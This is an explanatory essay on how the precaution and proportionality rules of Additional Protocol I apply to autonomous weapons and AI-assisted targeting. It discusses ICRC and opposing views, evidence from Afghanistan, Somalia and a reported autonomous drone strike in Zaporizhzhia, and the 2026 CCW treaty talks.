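Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 adds duties to reduce the harm even when it would not be excessive. The two articles roughly correspond to the moral requirements of proportionality and necessity.

| Provision | What the attacker must do |
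|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Take all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm |
| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Decide against an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be military, or the harm now looks excessive |
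| 57(2)(c) | Give effective advance warning if the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it |
| 57(3) | Choose the least dangerous objective for civilians when several offer a similar military advantage |

In this law, "means" are weapons and "methods" are ways of using them. The Protocol does not mention the hour of an attack, but the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law gives the timing of attacks as an example of what the rule on means and methods covers. This follows from the rule's purpose because, as the ICRC notes in the position paper, civilian harm depends on who is near the target, which depends on where and when the strike happens.

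Suppose an army plans to destroy an arms depot beside a factory. It expects to kill 20 workers at noon or one watchman at night, and the military advantage is the same. If the depot is important enough, 20 deaths might not be excessive, so Article 51 alone could permit the noon attack. Article 57 still requires the army to wait until night if it can. If the enemy will move the weapons by evening, waiting would lose the military advantage, and the noon attack is lawful only if 20 deaths are not excessive. If the depot holds only old uniforms, even the watchman's death may be excessive, in which case the army must not attack at either hour.

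"Feasible" means practicable in all the circumstances, including humanitarian and military ones. The duty resembles the slack rule described earlier, because the attacker must minimise harm among the practicable plans but need not give up the military aim. Article 57(3) similarly governs the choice between objectives only when they offer about the same military advantage. Neither provision quantifies the slack, and Article 51 gives no numerical rule for weighing lives against military advantage. Commanders have to judge both, which leaves them a good deal of latitude.

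That latitude has limits. Commanders must do everything feasible to get the information they need, rather than rely on what they already have. They must keep it up to date until the attack begins and, where feasible, during it. They must also count indirect harm, such as the effect on patients when an attack cuts off a hospital's electricity. In the ICRC's view, foreseeable harm counts no matter how late or far away it occurs. An impact measure with a discount factor, by contrast, would give less weight to later harm.

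The duty to cancel or suspend an attack also avoids a fault of the stepwise baseline, which gave a moving car no reason to brake for a pedestrian, because an attacker who has already launched must still stop if buses full of civilians pull up beside the target and stopping is feasible.

### A strike whose exact time and place are unknown

These rules depend on someone being able to judge an attack in its circumstances. The ICRC doubts that the users of many autonomous weapons can do this. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and strikes targets without human intervention after a person activates it. Sensors trigger the strike when they detect something that matches a general *target profile*, such as the shape or heat of a certain type of vehicle.

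The definition covers landmines and some guns that defend ships against missiles, whether or not they use artificial intelligence. It excludes drones that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target a person has picked. It also excludes *decision-support systems*, programs that help people find or choose targets.

Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose exactly what it will hit, or when or where. The ICRC argues that humans must still judge whether each strike is lawful, and that they can do so only before activation. They must therefore be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, anywhere in the area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee.

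The ICRC's test is stricter than a limit on average harm. In a hypothetical case, a weapon is active for ten hours on a road that enemy tanks use. No civilians are there for the first nine hours, but refugees are due in the tenth, when a strike would kill ten of them. The weapon will strike once, at a random moment, so the expected number of civilian deaths is one. Suppose one death would be acceptable for the destruction of a tank but ten would be excessive. The operation then passes a test of average harm but fails the ICRC's test, because a strike in the tenth hour would be unlawful. If the user switches the weapon off after nine hours, the operation passes both tests, and the army gives up only a tenth of its chances to hit a tank.

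For this reason the ICRC wants limits on how long and how widely such weapons operate, and on what they target. A warship or a tank is a military objective by its nature and remains one for as long as the weapon is active. But a lorry that carries soldiers in the morning may carry fleeing families in the afternoon and still fit the same target profile. A person's status can change even faster, and a sensor may not distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender from one about to raise it.

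The ICRC therefore calls for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict and explain. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons only against targets that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and with a human supervisor who can intervene. Armed forces already use most autonomous weapons in much this way, aiming them at missiles, radars and warships.

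The ICRC adds that an attacker cannot use the nature of a weapon as an excuse for failing to take precautions. If an autonomous weapon acts too fast for anyone to cancel a strike, or makes a warning impossible, the attacker must consider whether another weapon would allow these precautions. If one is available and would reduce the harm, the law may require the attacker to use it. A built-in feature such as automatic deactivation does not fulfil the duty by itself, although it can be a reason to prefer one autonomous weapon over another.

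### The case that such weapons can comply

In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, specialists in the law of armed conflict, argued that no existing rule bans autonomous weapons as such and that the lawfulness of an attack depends on how people use the weapon. A person still decides to send it and chooses the place, the period and the permitted targets. Armed forces already have methods for estimating civilian harm, and a person could set a cautious limit in advance and bar the weapon from striking when the expected harm exceeds it. They doubted that machines would soon be able to weigh military advantage by themselves, but thought that people could do much of the weighing beforehand.

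Defenders of this view can point out that every attacker acts under some uncertainty. Someone who fires a missile with a flight time of 20 minutes cannot know who will walk past the target in the meantime. The legal standard is what a commander could reasonably expect, not certainty. The ICRC accepts that standard and says the problem may exist with other weapons to a lesser degree. But a commander has far fewer possibilities to assess for a 20-minute flight to one known address than for three days across a whole district.

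The United States has argued in the treaty talks that autonomy can protect civilians. Sensors and software may identify objects and estimate the effects of a strike more accurately, and may deactivate a munition that has missed its opportunity to strike. A machine can also wait where frightened soldiers would shoot to protect themselves. If a machine can wait, the delay is feasible, so Article 57 may require it. American officials speak of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which need not include a human decision about each strike.

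CNA (2018), a research organisation that studies US military operations, argued that using autonomous weapons could itself be a "feasible precaution" under Article 57 if they hit the wrong people less often than other weapons do. The ICRC uses the same rule to argue for weapons under human control, but it could then favour autonomous ones. Schmitt and Thurnher accepted that the rule also forbids an attacker from using an autonomous weapon if another available system would achieve the same result with less civilian harm.

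The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgement and cannot delegate it to a machine, so a low error rate would not fully meet its objection. But CNA and the ICRC disagree less about practice than about principle. CNA recommends starting in settings where civilians are rare or easy to identify, such as air defence and underwater operations, and the ICRC would allow restricted use there. They disagree mainly about targeting people and about use in towns, where a user has the most possibilities to assess before activating the system.

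States also disagree about how to add up the advantage from several strikes. Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and others hold that an attacker should measure military advantage over the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this when the strikes are related, such as when several weapons hit the radars of one air-defence system. If the strikes are unrelated, it requires a separate judgement for each. Otherwise a user could activate a weapon for a month and use thirty useful strikes to justify a terrible one.

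### Afghanistan: precautions before the trigger

CNA found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. Soldiers also misidentified one another, and friendly fire caused 17% of US casualties in the major combat operations in Iraq in 2003. CNA used this record to test the belief that a person will notice what a machine would miss, which underlies much of the case for human control.

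From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan changed its procedures so that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Planners considered the risk to civilians more carefully. Before an operation, they used surveillance to learn what normal civilian activity in the area looked like. CNA reports that these changes reduced civilian casualties and did not appear to make the missions less effective.

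This is the best available evidence that the duty to take precautions need not conflict with the military aim, but it is a judgement about a whole war, not an experiment. The force changed several procedures in the same period, and troop numbers and the fighting also changed, so the data cannot isolate the effect of studying civilian activity. "No apparent cost" means only that the analysts found none.

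The finding gives limited support to autonomous weapons. It shows that people make mistakes when deciding whether to fire, but not that machines would make fewer. The remedy that seemed to work was more human judgement earlier in the process. CNA concludes that human judgement remains essential and that armed forces should spread it across planning, policy and testing. It also warns that obeying the rules is not enough, and cites a study in which self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary cars but were never at fault. That figure dates from the first years of testing, but the warning still applies, because a weapon could satisfy every legal rule and still kill more civilians than another lawful option.

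### Somalia: more strikes and more deaths

*Project Maven* is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to detect people, vehicles and other objects in video from drones and other sensors. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that introducing Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. The journalist Katrina Manson reported that Maven reached a base there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures from Shabibi's companion article in The Intercept. The deaths are the minimum that Airwars documented, and the ratios and deaths per strike are calculated from the counts.

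| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilian deaths, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

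These numbers cannot show that AI caused either change. The comparison has no control group, and shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the rules for strikes. The rise in the share of strikes that hurt civilians could also be due to chance. If the true counts were 9 of 64 and 31 of 153, a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than one time in four. According to Bot Mutiny, the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept concedes in its article that establishing AI's role is nearly impossible.

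The figures count against a confident claim that AI-assisted targeting had already made strikes safer for civilians. Shabibi (2026) rejects that claim, made by advocates of the technology, in the summary line of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. AI could make each strike safer and still increase total deaths by leading an army to strike more often. Article 57 does not prevent this, because its duties apply to each attack and set no limit on the number of lawful attacks.

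A case from Syria illustrates the difference between detecting something and knowing what it is. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to a survivor, the men inside were farm workers on their way home. The helicopters killed two of them and blew off the survivor's arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review, Shabibi writes. The software was correct that there was a vehicle, but people had the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify that it was a military target.

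People made the final decisions, so Maven is a decision-support system and falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. The Somali figures therefore provide little evidence about weapons that select their own targets.

### Zaporizhzhia: a drone nobody could call back

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators think the drone was autonomous. It flew in a group of about six drones that transmitted no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drones contained small commercial computers, and the investigators said the code showed which kinds of object the system had learned to recognise and attack.

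By their account, an operator sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it was to pick its own final target, such as a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before it got that far. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system caused civilian deaths.

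The evidence comes from one side in the war, and the published photographs do not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. We also cannot calculate an error rate from a single case, and a piloted drone can hit a building too. As far as the reports show, the drone failed at flying rather than mistaking a civilian for a soldier.

If the account is right, the case still fits the ICRC's concerns closely. The proposed restrictions would have ruled out this use on two grounds, because a petrol station is not a military objective by nature and civilians are likely to be there at almost any hour. Without a radio link, nobody could have cancelled the attack when people came into view, so nobody could take precautions after launch. But a person made the most important choice, which was to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. Existing law applies to that choice,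 whatever the drone did on arrival.

Similar cases may follow, because both armies are testing weapons that choose their own targets. Meduza reports that, according to Ukraine, Russia has been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. It also reports that Ukraine is running its own tests in occupied Crimea, where no deaths had been reported by late August.

### The 2026 treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The parties act by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

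Supporters of a new protocol argue that states read the existing rules differently and that specific limits would settle what the rules require. The ICRC cites the history of landmines, which states restricted in 1980 and restricted further in 1996. Most states concluded that this did not protect civilians well enough, and in 1997 they agreed to ban mines that a person sets off. States acted on blinding lasers before the weapon had spread. Opponents answer that humanitarian law already covers every weapon, and that a ban could rule out systems that might spare civilians. Nobody yet has the comparative error rates needed to test this last claim, and CNA urged states in 2018 to collect them.

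Agreement seemed possible in the autumn of 2026. According to a UN transcript, the convention's expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September. The report set out elements for an instrument but left its legal form open. On 23 October, the Peruvian diplomat who was to chair the relevant committee proposed a mandate to negotiate a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject six days later.

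The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

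Løvold (2026), who openly favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text changed over the last night. At about 02:00, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By 03:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

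The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Jurist reports that the Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The expert group works by consensus, so the states that blocked a mandate in November can block a binding text in 2028.
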